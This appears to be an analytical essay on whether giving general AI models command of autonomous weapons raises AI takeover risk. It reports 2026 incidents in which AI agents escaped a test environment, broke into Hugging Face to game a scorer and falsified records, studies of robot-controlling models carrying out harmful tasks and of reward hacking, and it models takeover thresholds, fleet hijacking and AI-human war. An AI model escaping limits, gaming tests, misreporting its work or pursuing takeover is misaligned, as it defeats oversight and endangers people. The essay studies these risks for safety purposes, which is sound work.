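The United States has been the most open about its plans. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will add its own component.

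Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was to build a system that can adapt rather than bet on one type of drone. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the new manager will bring soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs together in Project Agincourt, a programme meant to lead to the command. The command isn't expected to exist until about a year after the announcement. The plan shows a firm intention to buy and use more autonomous systems, but not how much general AI they will contain.

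The Pentagon's budget reached $1 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, up more than 13 per cent in a year. The four AI companies' awards total $800 million, less than a thousandth of that. This small share is a poor guide to the models' importance, because software can affect thousands of decisions and still cost less than a warship. Klare also expects AI to enter nuclear command during a modernisation that will cost an estimated $154 billion over ten years. Its likely uses include calculating the paths of enemy missiles and proposing responses to an attack.

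At the UN in 2026, a US official argued that human judgment in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant", and that new standards should not stigmatise innovation. In September, the American and Russian delegations had a draft UN text changed to remove a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RTVI and Fakti.bg.

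That negotiation is the most recent evidence of Russia's official intentions. Russia was also one of only three states that voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. Its position at the UN is at least consistent with what its army does. Russia has already fielded the Lancet, and Glavcom reports that both sides in Ukraine increasingly rely on autonomous systems to hit targets.

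China's position is harder to interpret. Its 2018 proposal at the UN would leave most weapons outside the definition, so China could support a ban on that basis with very little effect on its army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two Chinese systems as demonstrated, the Jetank drone carrier and the JARI-USV-A uncrewed patrol ship, and none as deployed. The lack of deployed systems on the list may reflect secrecy as much as caution. China also takes part indirectly in the war in Ukraine by supplying an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, according to Kempkey and colleagues.

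### How far general models have moved towards command

A general model could gain control of weapons in stages. It might start by summarising intelligence, then propose and rank targets, and then assign a weapon to each. After that it could send orders that a person has approved, and finally orders that take effect unless somebody objects.

In the Iran war, a general model had reached the stage of proposing and ranking targets. The Pentagon's planned network of agents could extend models' role to deciding which unit does what, which is part of battle management. The new targeting doctrine anticipates the last stage. Fury has demonstrated much of the process with a few robots. No public account describes a general model sending attack orders to weapons in combat without a person's approval.

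The suppliers' limits leave some room for general models to direct swarms. OpenAI's principles from August 2026 rule out uses of force "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". A swarm directed by a general model might meet those conditions if an officer set the search area and authorised the mission, depending on what "appropriate" means.

American review rules may also leave a gap, because officials could examine every drone carefully and pay much less attention to the model that commands them. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would also make it easier to see when a model had gone from advising to commanding.

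The evidence so far supports the sceptics on munitions, which still contain mostly narrow software. It gives Khursheed and Turner more support on headquarters, where a general model already influences whom an army attacks. Such a model still seems to lack a direct connection to the weapons and the authority to use that connection, but the United States is building systems that could provide the connection.

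## How reliably capable AI models keep to their orders in robots and as agents

Even if an armed force gave a general model direct control of its weapons, Khursheed and Turner's argument would hold only if the model also acted outside its orders. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model would do this with real weapons. The closest evidence comes from general models that control ordinary robots and from software agents that exceeded their authority in 2026.

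### From camera images to movement

Engineers can connect a general model to a robot in two main ways. The model can choose from ready-made skills, such as "pick up" or "pour", and leave older software to work out the movements, or it can produce the movements itself. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name "vision-language-action model" for the second kind, which takes in images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly generates control commands.

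Suppose somebody tells a robot to put a watering can in a green bin. A camera takes a picture, and the model converts both the picture and the sentence into tokens, small units of data that one neural network can process together. The network then outputs a list of numbers, such as a speed for each joint and a setting for the gripper. The motors carry these out for a fraction of a second, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) writes one step of the cycle as:

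a_t = π(o_t, l)

Here o_t is what the robot senses at step t, l is the instruction, π is the trained model and a_t is the list of numbers. The instruction stays the same while the images change. Some models generate these commands up to 50 times a second.

The model learns tasks such as finding the bin from recorded demonstrations rather than hand-written rules. The early model RT-1 learned from 130,000 recordings of 700 tasks. Most later models start from a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, which helps them cope with new surroundings. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it can control an entire humanoid robot, while a separate model plans tasks that last several minutes. The company also says that a smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed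 robot from fewer than 200 examples. If that is right, developers could move a model from one machine to another fairly easily, along with its faults.

A traditional factory arm repeats a fixed program, so safety engineers can map everywhere it will go and build a cage around that space. Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that this approach fails once a robot makes up its plan on the spot. Tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so engineers can't prevent the injury by banning the movement without also stopping the robot from pouring drinks. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis works best when engineers can trace an accident to a broken part. An AI system might cause an accident while working exactly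 as trained.

Engineers can still limit the damage without predicting the plan. Barez proposes zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, plus a physical emergency brake. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) would favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. But a weapon meant to hit soldiers can't have a protective zone around everyone. An armed force would have to limit where the weapon can go, how long it can operate and how much ammunition it carries, and enforce those limits with hardware that the model can't change.

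### Robots that obey when they should refuse

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse it when they control a robot. They gave seven leading models five tasks, including stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring bleach and ammonia into the same cup.

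The models refused 73 per cent of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 19 per cent when they steered a simulated robot's grippers using camera images. Sun and colleagues then ran six of the models on a physical robot. These refused in 18 per cent of the 612 trials in which they set the position of the grippers, and in 41 per cent of the 252 trials in which they set the angles of the joints. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the physical robot.

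Some models failed to recognise the objects, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. When Sun and colleagues told the simulated robot's model what the objects were, it still refused only 18 per cent of the time. On the physical robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead with the task in 18 of those. The study used one wording for each task and ran few trials for each combination of model and task, so the overall drop is much better evidence than any single model's score.

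A larger experiment found that the drop doesn't affect every model. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. One instruction, for example, was to put everything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, when one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was only for reagents. The experiment covered eleven tasks and 11,480 episodes, including control episodes without the hazard. Across all six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent when the models controlled a simulated arm.

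Nearly all of that rise came from three models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. The three models with private weights showed no measurable rise. An armed force that wants to avoid a supplier's restrictions has good reason to choose a downloadable model, so it might end up with one of the less safe ones.

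Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models became less likely to refuse in Sun and colleagues' simulation, but their rate of unsafe actions stayed at or below 10 per cent in every setting of Alt's. The difference may come from how the models controlled the robot. In Alt's study they called ready-made skills and could look up laboratory records and speak to the operator, whereas in Sun and colleagues' they had to steer the grippers. If so, an army couldn't assume that a model that behaved well with one set of controls would behave well with another.

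In 73 per cent of Alt's unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. Alt also had the operator push back when a model refused, without giving it any new information about the hazard. Most of the models that reversed a refusal did so after the first reassurance. A model controlling a drone might similarly warn that a suspected rocket launcher may be a timber lorry, then attack after a tired officer says it is fine without checking.

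The two GPT models never gave in during 1,131 episodes with pushback, but they left between 19 and 28 per cent of the harmless tasks unfinished. An army might find such caution unacceptable and train the models out of it. Alt's results come from one simulated robot arm and only eleven tasks, so they can't show how often this would happen in the field.

Better planning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 somewhat older models on written planning tasks for robots. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks, but about 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that the following relationship fits the results closely:

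share of tasks completed safely ≈ planning ability × danger avoidance

Planning ability is the share of tasks for which the model finds a workable plan, and danger avoidance is the share in which it avoids the danger, whether or not the plan works. Suppose a model avoids danger half the time. If its planning ability rises from 50 to 100 per cent, the share of tasks for which it finds a safe, workable plan rises from 25 to 50 per cent, but so does the share for which it finds a dangerous, workable plan. Among the 18 open-source models, planning ability ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, while danger avoidance ranged from 38 to 57 per cent. Three proprietary models avoided danger in 71 to 81 per cent of tasks, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

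Models that generate movements directly have safety problems too. In *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), three vision-language-action models moved in every scene that contained a hazard, such as a human hand or a fire. The test counted any movement as unsafe, so the 100 per cent rate is less serious than it sounds. Safety training reduced another model's rate of unsafe movement from 98.92 to 9.67 per cent. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested 24 such models and found that a robot can complete its task while acting unsafely, which an army that counted only destroyed targets would miss.

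A robot that stabs a doll on request is following orders, so these experiments give little direct support to the idea that a model would turn its weapons on its owners. They are better evidence that a model that behaves safely in a chat may not do so when it controls a robot, which makes it harder to certify a model before giving it a weapon. They also matter for Forethought's argument about coups, because a model might refuse an illegal order in a written loyalty test but carry it out when it controls the robots.

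### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Software agents provide more direct evidence of models going beyond their orders. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model.

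Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

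Many of these agents had been given exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still joined in. They also tried to hide what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

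The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active, and other agents delegated parts of the work they had been given. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that would help the others. This gives some support to the worry that copies of a model in different command posts might act together, though these agents faced the same immediate problem and could talk to each other.

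OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and apparently only a small share of them took part in breaking into another company. If there were 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5 per cent.

People also had some warning, but they misjudged an alert. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious agent activity on June 27, but they decided that the evaluation could continue.

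In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8 per cent) agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of anything. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 persistently, and possibly deceptively, tried to get a software maintainer to accept code, which the maintainer rejected. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part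 of the exercise, the case is better evidence of poor judgment than of a willingness to harm people.

Anthropic had disclosed similar cases on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations since April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

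The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so shelving it suggests that the company took the problem seriously. The case also shows that a developer can find such behaviour before release, but a government at war might use the model despite the same test results.

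### From exceeding a task to seeking power

Carlsmith argues that an AI may seek access and resources because they help with whatever it is trying to do. The July attack fits that argument on a small scale, because the agents broke into other people's systems to do better on a test. But none of the public evidence shows an agent seeking lasting power over people. Activity fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended, and the agents seem to have pursued a passing score more than anything that would outlast the test.

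The setting also made hacking more likely. The agents were assigned to break into software, so they had to avoid breaking into the wrong software. A model that plans drone flights has no such assignment, and an attack on another computer might never come up. But a military model's task may have no clear end. A task like "get this exercise marked as solved" ends when the mark appears, while an order to "keep the strait open" gives a model a reason to keep its access for as long as the order stands. No incident has tested whether models would behave worse under such an order.

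Both OpenAI and AISI ran their tests with some safeguards reduced or switched off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This is reassuring about ordinary customers but less so about armed forces, which may ask for a version without those guardrails because their work includes hacking and killing. They would then need another way to monitor the model.

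The robots in the experiments seem to fail by obeying too readily and the agents in the incidents by ignoring limits, yet both kept working towards the task when they had information that should have stopped them. A misaligned planning model might do the same without being hostile to its commanders. If its task were to destroy launchers and an officer cancelled it, the model might treat the officer as another obstacle. This is still conjecture, but the incidents make it harder to dismiss because some of the agents knew the limits of their authority and exceeded them.

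### Training a model to kill

A general model that refuses to help with violence is of little use for choosing targets, so an armed force would probably want to retrain it. The retraining could affect what the model does outside combat. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. Afterwards, when asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans.

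In a second version of the experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write much the same code, but it didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. So the misbehaviour depended more on the code's apparent purpose than on the code itself.

Military training would presumably present killing as lawful and authorised, so it is more like the security class than the hidden sabotage. On this evidence, a model that learns to pick out enemy launchers under the law of war needn't become hostile to people in general. It might even learn restraint if the examples include many targets it should reject.

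Badly designed rewards could be more dangerous than the lethal subject matter of a model's training. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire and begins to attack construction sites and fireworks. A targeting model could plausibly learn to label timber lorries as launchers if its trainers rewarded it for every launcher it reported destroyed.

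*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that this kind of cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. An army could use the same method, but its model would still misreport lorries.

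The refusals that models had learned in text mostly didn't carry over to Sun and colleagues' robots. Training a model for lethal military tasks might likewise affect its behavior only in those tasks, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which trained behaviors will carry over to other settings.

No published study appears to have trained a general model to choose human targets and then measured its behaviour on unrelated work. Researchers could test this fairly by training one copy of a model on lawful targeting decisions and another on an equal amount of military logistics, then giving both the same civilian tasks and seeing which exceeded its authority more often. An armed force could run this test without weapons, before fielding anything.

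Even if lethal training made a model worse, it would change only the copy that received it. Models that companies use for medicine or programming would be unaffected unless a developer built later versions from the military copy or reused its training data. An army that kept its retrained models separate would therefore limit the damage to its own systems, but those systems would control its weapons.

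## At what level of AI capability extra weapons would decide the outcome

An armed force that gives a misaligned general model command of its drones adds to the risk of a takeover only if the model is capable enough to win with the drones but not without them. So Khursheed and Turner disagree with the sceptics partly about how capable an AI will be when it first tries to take over.

### Two thresholds

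On the invented scale used earlier, the threshold for a takeover is 80 without normalisation (T₀) and 60 with it (T₁). A few more invented figures are enough to calculate the added risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI attempts a takeover. If one does, there is a 60 per cent chance that its capability is below both thresholds, a 15 per cent chance that it is between them, and a 25 per cent chance that it is above both. If every successful takeover is an existential catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is:

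without normalisation: 5% × 25% = 1.25%

with normalisation: 5% × (15% + 25%) = 2.0%

Normalisation adds 0.75 percentage points, the chance of an attempt multiplied by the share of attempts that fall between the thresholds. The table varies that share while keeping the chance of an attempt at 5 per cent and the share above both thresholds at 25 per cent.

| Share between the thresholds | Risk without normalisation | Risk with normalisation | Added risk, in percentage points |
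|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 1.25% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 1.25% | 2.75% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.25% | 3.75% | 2.5 |

Some sceptics expect a hostile AI to win anyway, so they think nearly every attempt will come from AIs above 80. Others find takeover far-fetched and think nearly every attempt will come from AIs below 60. If either group is right, the middle share is close to zero and so is the added risk. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI could beat the world's combined forces if it pursued that goal. That may well be true of some future AI, but it doesn't show that the first AI to try will be that capable.

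With a middle share of 15 per cent, normalisation adds 0.75 percentage points to the risk, but the relative increase depends on what share of attempts comes from above both thresholds. If that share is 5 per cent, the risk rises fourfold, from 0.25 to 1 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, the risk rises by less than a fifth, from 4 to 4.75 per cent.

Real thresholds would not be this sharp. An AI at 70 might have a 20 per cent chance of winning without an army's drones and a 60 per cent chance with them. A more realistic formula is:

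added risk = P(attempt) × average increase in the chance of success

The average covers all the levels of capability an AI might have when it tries. If the weapons raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points between the thresholds and by 5 points elsewhere, the average increase would be about 10 points and the added risk about 0.5 points.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a similar middle range, the "Goldilocks zone", when he asks how capable an AI would be when it sought power over people. If it is too weak, it can't get that power. If it is extremely capable, it has little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance, so it has less reason to control anyone. Bales thinks AI might pass through the zone if its capabilities rise fairly continuously. But he also considers that the zone might not exist, because any AI able to control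 people might already be too capable to need to.

A similar doubt applies to the gap between T₁ and T₀. Any AI capable enough to defeat everyone else's forces with a captured army might also be able to win without one, which would make the two thresholds almost the same. How far apart they are depends on what the weapons can do, who else can reach them and what people can do in response.

### How many machines an AI could command at once

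Two hundred autonomous drones would barely lower the capability threshold, whatever software they ran. Even a million single-use drones that each killed one person would kill only about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Drones would be more useful to an AI for defending the data centres, power stations and human accomplices it relied on against people trying to stop it.

That might take far fewer of them, just as Forethought thinks a few battalions could be enough for a coup. But an AI trying to take over the world would also have to deal with other countries' armed forces, which have much less reason to stand aside.

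An AI could also attack with machines that were not built as weapons. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other driverless vehicles block the highways, and autonomous locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be in direct danger, and the United States loses the use of a third of its container-shipping capacity.

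If civilian robots became that common and that easy to hijack, an AI could get some of its force without an army. This would lower T₀ and narrow the gap between the thresholds, so civilian robots could make autonomous weapons matter less while making a takeover more likely overall.

The outcome also depends on whether the machines share software. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a hostile state or a rogue AI could exploit a flaw common to many robots. Suppose an army has ten fleets of drones, and a rogue AI has a 50 per cent chance of capturing each and needs at least eight to win. If the fleets run unrelated software, so that capturing one doesn't help with the next, the AI's chance of winning is about 5.5 per cent. If all ten have the same flaw, it captures either all of them or none, and its chance of winning is 50 per cent.

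Variety increases the risk, however, if the AI needs only a few fleets to win. If it needed two and had a 50 per cent chance of capturing each fleet, it would have a 99 per cent chance of capturing at least two of ten unrelated fleets, but a 50 per cent chance if all ten were identical. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, is therefore safest when the AI could not win with only one or two fleets.

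### Whether the AI can reach the weapons

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives two reasons to doubt that an AI could leave an enemy defenceless by hacking. It notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has every reason to use everything it has. It also argues that even a very capable AI would have no reliable way into an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks.

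This is a good reason to think T₀ is high where armed forces keep their weapons isolated, but a much weaker reason to think T₁ is high, because a general model that commands the drones is already inside the air gap.

The same problem limits two of the safeguards that Vermeer and colleagues propose for mobile robots: blocking wireless signals except from authorised controllers, and installing software updates only over a cable while the robot is parked at an authorised charging station. These measures would make it harder for an outside AI to hijack a fleet, but they would not stop a misaligned model that was the authorised controller or had written the update.

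Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keeping artificial general intelligence out of robots' control software. Robots would instead run narrow software, which a more general AI could write. They separately propose that such an AI should need a person's direct authorisation and supervision to build or download a robot's controller. This second rule matters for weapons because a misaligned model could otherwise write target-recognition software that works normally until it receives a particular signal.

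### Fuel, ammunition and repair

In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre contrasts cyberwarfare with physical warfare, which depends on logistics. If people still charge, load and repair the drones, they can stop an AI's army within days by refusing to work, as long as they realise what is happening and the drones can't force them to continue.

This is one reason to worry about robots' abilities other than shooting. Vermeer and colleagues consider robots riskiest when they can move around easily, handle objects skillfully, and run a very general AI on their own computers. A robot that could move and use its hands could do much of the support work. If it also ran its own AI, people couldn't disable it by cutting its data link.

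A small attack drone has only the first of these abilities. It can kill the engineers at a power station, but it can't run the station. Foundation's Phantom, the humanoid robot that loads a mortar, is an early attempt at a machine that can also do manual work. An army that bought thousands of capable humanoids to carry supplies might therefore lower the threshold more than one that bought as many attack drones.

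Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving a robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They would ban selling armed, generally capable robots to civilians, even if armed forces could still have them. Their paper excludes robots that an enemy state builds for war, so it is better evidence about which combinations of abilities are dangerous than about how dangerous a robot army would be.

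### Killing everyone and ruling everyone

How much support an AI needs also depends on what it intends to do with people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that wanted to kill everyone and keep running afterwards would need machines to do the work people now do. People can live through a long blackout, but an AI needs a constant supply of electricity. It would also need its data centres repaired and new chips made.

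The essay first explains why some people think only nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that copy themselves, could supply all this. People would see ordinary robot factories and attack them before the AI finished building them. Nanotechnology might let the AI prepare in secret, kill everyone at once and stop relying on a few data centres that people could bomb or switch off.

But the essay then describes a slower route that needs neither nanotechnology nor extreme intelligence. The AI first takes power in one country with the help of human collaborators and governs through puppets. Next it has robots build more robots, probably underground, until it controls an economy comparable in size to the world's. It attacks other countries only after this, using biological and nuclear weapons, and sends swarms of drones against the survivors.

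The essay guesses that the building stage might take about a year. That seems far too short for an economy of that size, especially since the essay calls chip factories the main difficulty. Lee's doubts about secret factories apply here too, although an AI that already controlled a government would get permits more easily. A longer building stage would give other countries more time to notice and attack.

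In this plan, autonomous weapons could defend the country while the robot economy was growing, and they could hunt survivors at the end. They wouldn't make chips or repair power lines, so the hardest part of the plan would remain. For an AI that wants to outlive humanity, access to an army's drones might therefore lower the capability threshold only slightly.

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that his team at RAND had identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and be able to carry on without human support. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. An army's autonomous weapons could give an AI some control over physical systems and might reduce the number of people it had to persuade,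 but they would not let it carry on without human support.

But the robotic-infrastructure essay points out that an AI could dominate the world without robots by enslaving people instead of killing them. People would keep the power stations running and load the drones because the drones would attack them if they refused. If this were permanent, it would still be an existential catastrophe. Armed machines matter much more to this outcome than to extinction, since an AI that rules by threats needs a way to carry them out.

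The thresholds for the two outcomes could therefore be very different. On the invented scale, normalisation might lower the threshold for ruling people from 80 to 60, but lower the threshold for killing everyone and surviving only from 95 to 93. Someone who considers only extinction could reasonably conclude that the weapons add little risk, even if they considerably raise the risk of permanent subjugation.

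### Whether people could fight back

An autonomous force adds more danger if it replaces human soldiers than if it supplements them. Suppose a country has 100 human units and adds 40 autonomous ones, all equally strong. If an AI captures the autonomous units, it has 40 units against 100. If the country instead replaces 40 of its human units with autonomous ones, the AI has 40 against 60.

The remaining human units must also be able to fight without the captured systems. If their radios, maps and fuel deliveries depend on the same network, only 20 out of 60 units might be able to fight. An army could find out how many in peacetime by holding exercises with the general model switched off.

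People would also have their own AI systems, which Bales notes could help them retaliate even if they were less sophisticated than the hostile AI. If several advanced AIs had comparable power, people might ally with some of them against others. Either kind of help would raise the capability a hostile AI needed to win, unless the systems people relied on shared its misaligned aim.

### How fast capability rises

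The faster AI improves, the less time it spends between the thresholds. Suppose the most advanced misaligned AI has a 1 per cent chance of attempting a takeover each month. If its capability rose by one point a month, it would take 20 months to go from 60 to 80, and the chance of an attempt during that time would be about 18 per cent. If its capability rose by ten points a month, it would take two months, and the chance would be about 2 per cent.

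Very fast progress therefore supports the sceptics' claim that autonomous weapons add little. But such progress doesn't make people safer, because an AI that makes its attempt after passing a capability level of 80 will win regardless of what weapons armed forces have.

Armed forces also need time to buy weapons and connect them. If AI capability rose from 60 to 80 within a few months, the only weapons available to it would be those that existed when the rise began. A slower rise would give governments more time to make the weapons safe, but they could also use that time to build more of them and put general models in command.

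### Whether an AI would fight or bargain

The estimates so far put the chance of an attempt at 5 per cent in both worlds. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives a reason to doubt that the chance is the same in both, because an AI that can't win easily has to weigh the downsides of trying, and access to weapons changes how it weighs them.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines the choice using the bargaining model, a standard theory of why states fight. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. If the AI's chance of victory is p, the two sides can expect:

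value of war to the AI = p × (1 − d)

value of war to people = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If p is 50 per cent and war destroys 20 per cent of the pot, each side can expect 0.4 of the pot from war. Peace preserves the whole pot, so any settlement that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both sides. Without a settlement, the AI does better by fighting if its present share is below 0.4.

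Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that the AI has a share of 0.3 and that access to an army's drones raises its chance of victory from 30 to 60 per cent. The value of war to the AI doubles from 0.24 to 0.48, which is now more than its share in peace, so it would do better to fight unless people offered it at least 0.48. They would have good reason to make that offer, since they could expect only 0.32 from a war.

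In this model, better weapons don't necessarily lead to war, because people may give up resources to the AI instead. Those concessions could also be dangerous if the AI used what it gained to demand more later. For war to break out between two rational sides, something has to prevent them from reaching a settlement or trusting it. Goldstein discusses three such problems.

People and AI may disagree about who would win a war between them. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that a benchmark score can't easily be converted into a chance of victory, and that there has been no war between people and AI to learn from. Both sides may also bluff. Many people may assume that AI will always be docile, and so treat their own victory as certain.

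Suppose the AI correctly believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but people think it has only a 10 per cent chance. The AI expects to get 0.48 of the pot from war, and people expect to get 0.72. Those shares add up to 1.2, so no division of the pot can satisfy both. Normalisation could cause this kind of mistake if commanders didn't know how many drones the model could direct.

The balance of power may also be shifting. A side that expects to become weaker has a reason to fight now, because it can't trust its rival to keep a bargain once the rival is stronger. Goldstein worries mainly that people will attack an AI that is improving quickly, or that the AI will expect this and attack first. Sudden jumps in capability are especially dangerous because they leave less time to find an alternative to fighting.

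Some bargains themselves also shift power. Goldstein's example is an off switch, which weakens an AI as soon as it accepts one. Disconnecting a model from an army's weapons would have the same effect. If officers discovered that the model was misaligned and scheduled its removal for next month, it would have a reason to use the weapons before then. It may therefore be safer never to grant such access than to rely on withdrawing it later.

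The last problem Goldstein raises is how to keep a war limited once it has started. Human enemies can sometimes settle on an obvious limit, such as stopping at a coastline or not bombing cities, without a formal agreement. This works partly because both sides have cities to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

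In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Without a familiar line to stop at, both sides may be less confident than that.

Goldstein's analysis fits the range between the thresholds fairly well. He limits it to a wide middle range of AI power, because much weaker systems pose little risk and vastly stronger ones have no need to bargain, just as people have no need to bargain with ants. The analysis also assumes that the sides mostly act rationally and that the AI systems can coordinate well enough to fight. A misaligned planning model that simply keeps attacking after an officer cancels its task might not behave as the analysis assumes.

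Bales adds that an AI may gain more from trading with people than from forcing them to work, since even the winner of a war suffers losses. This is a good reason to expect fewer attempts to use force. But if thousands of drones already follow the AI's orders, it would lose less by using force and be less likely to fail, so normalising autonomous weapons weakens the reason to trade.

These choices can raise or lower the added risk in the original example. If ready weapons raised the chance of an attempt from 5 to 8 per cent, and the shares above and below the thresholds stayed the same, the risk with normalisation would be 3.2 per cent instead of 2. The added risk would be 1.95 percentage points, more than twice the original figure.

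Alternatively, suppose that every AI between the thresholds would wait if it had no access to weapons, and that half of these AIs would later become capable enough to win without weapons. The risk without normalisation would rise from 1.25 to about 1.6 per cent. Normalisation would then add only about 0.4 percentage points, because some of the takeovers it made possible would have happened later anyway.

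### Failed attempts as warnings

A failed early attempt by an AI might also prompt governments to disconnect general models from their weapons before a more capable AI tried. In the original example, 60 per cent of attempts come from AIs below both thresholds, so they fail even where armed forces have accepted autonomous killing.

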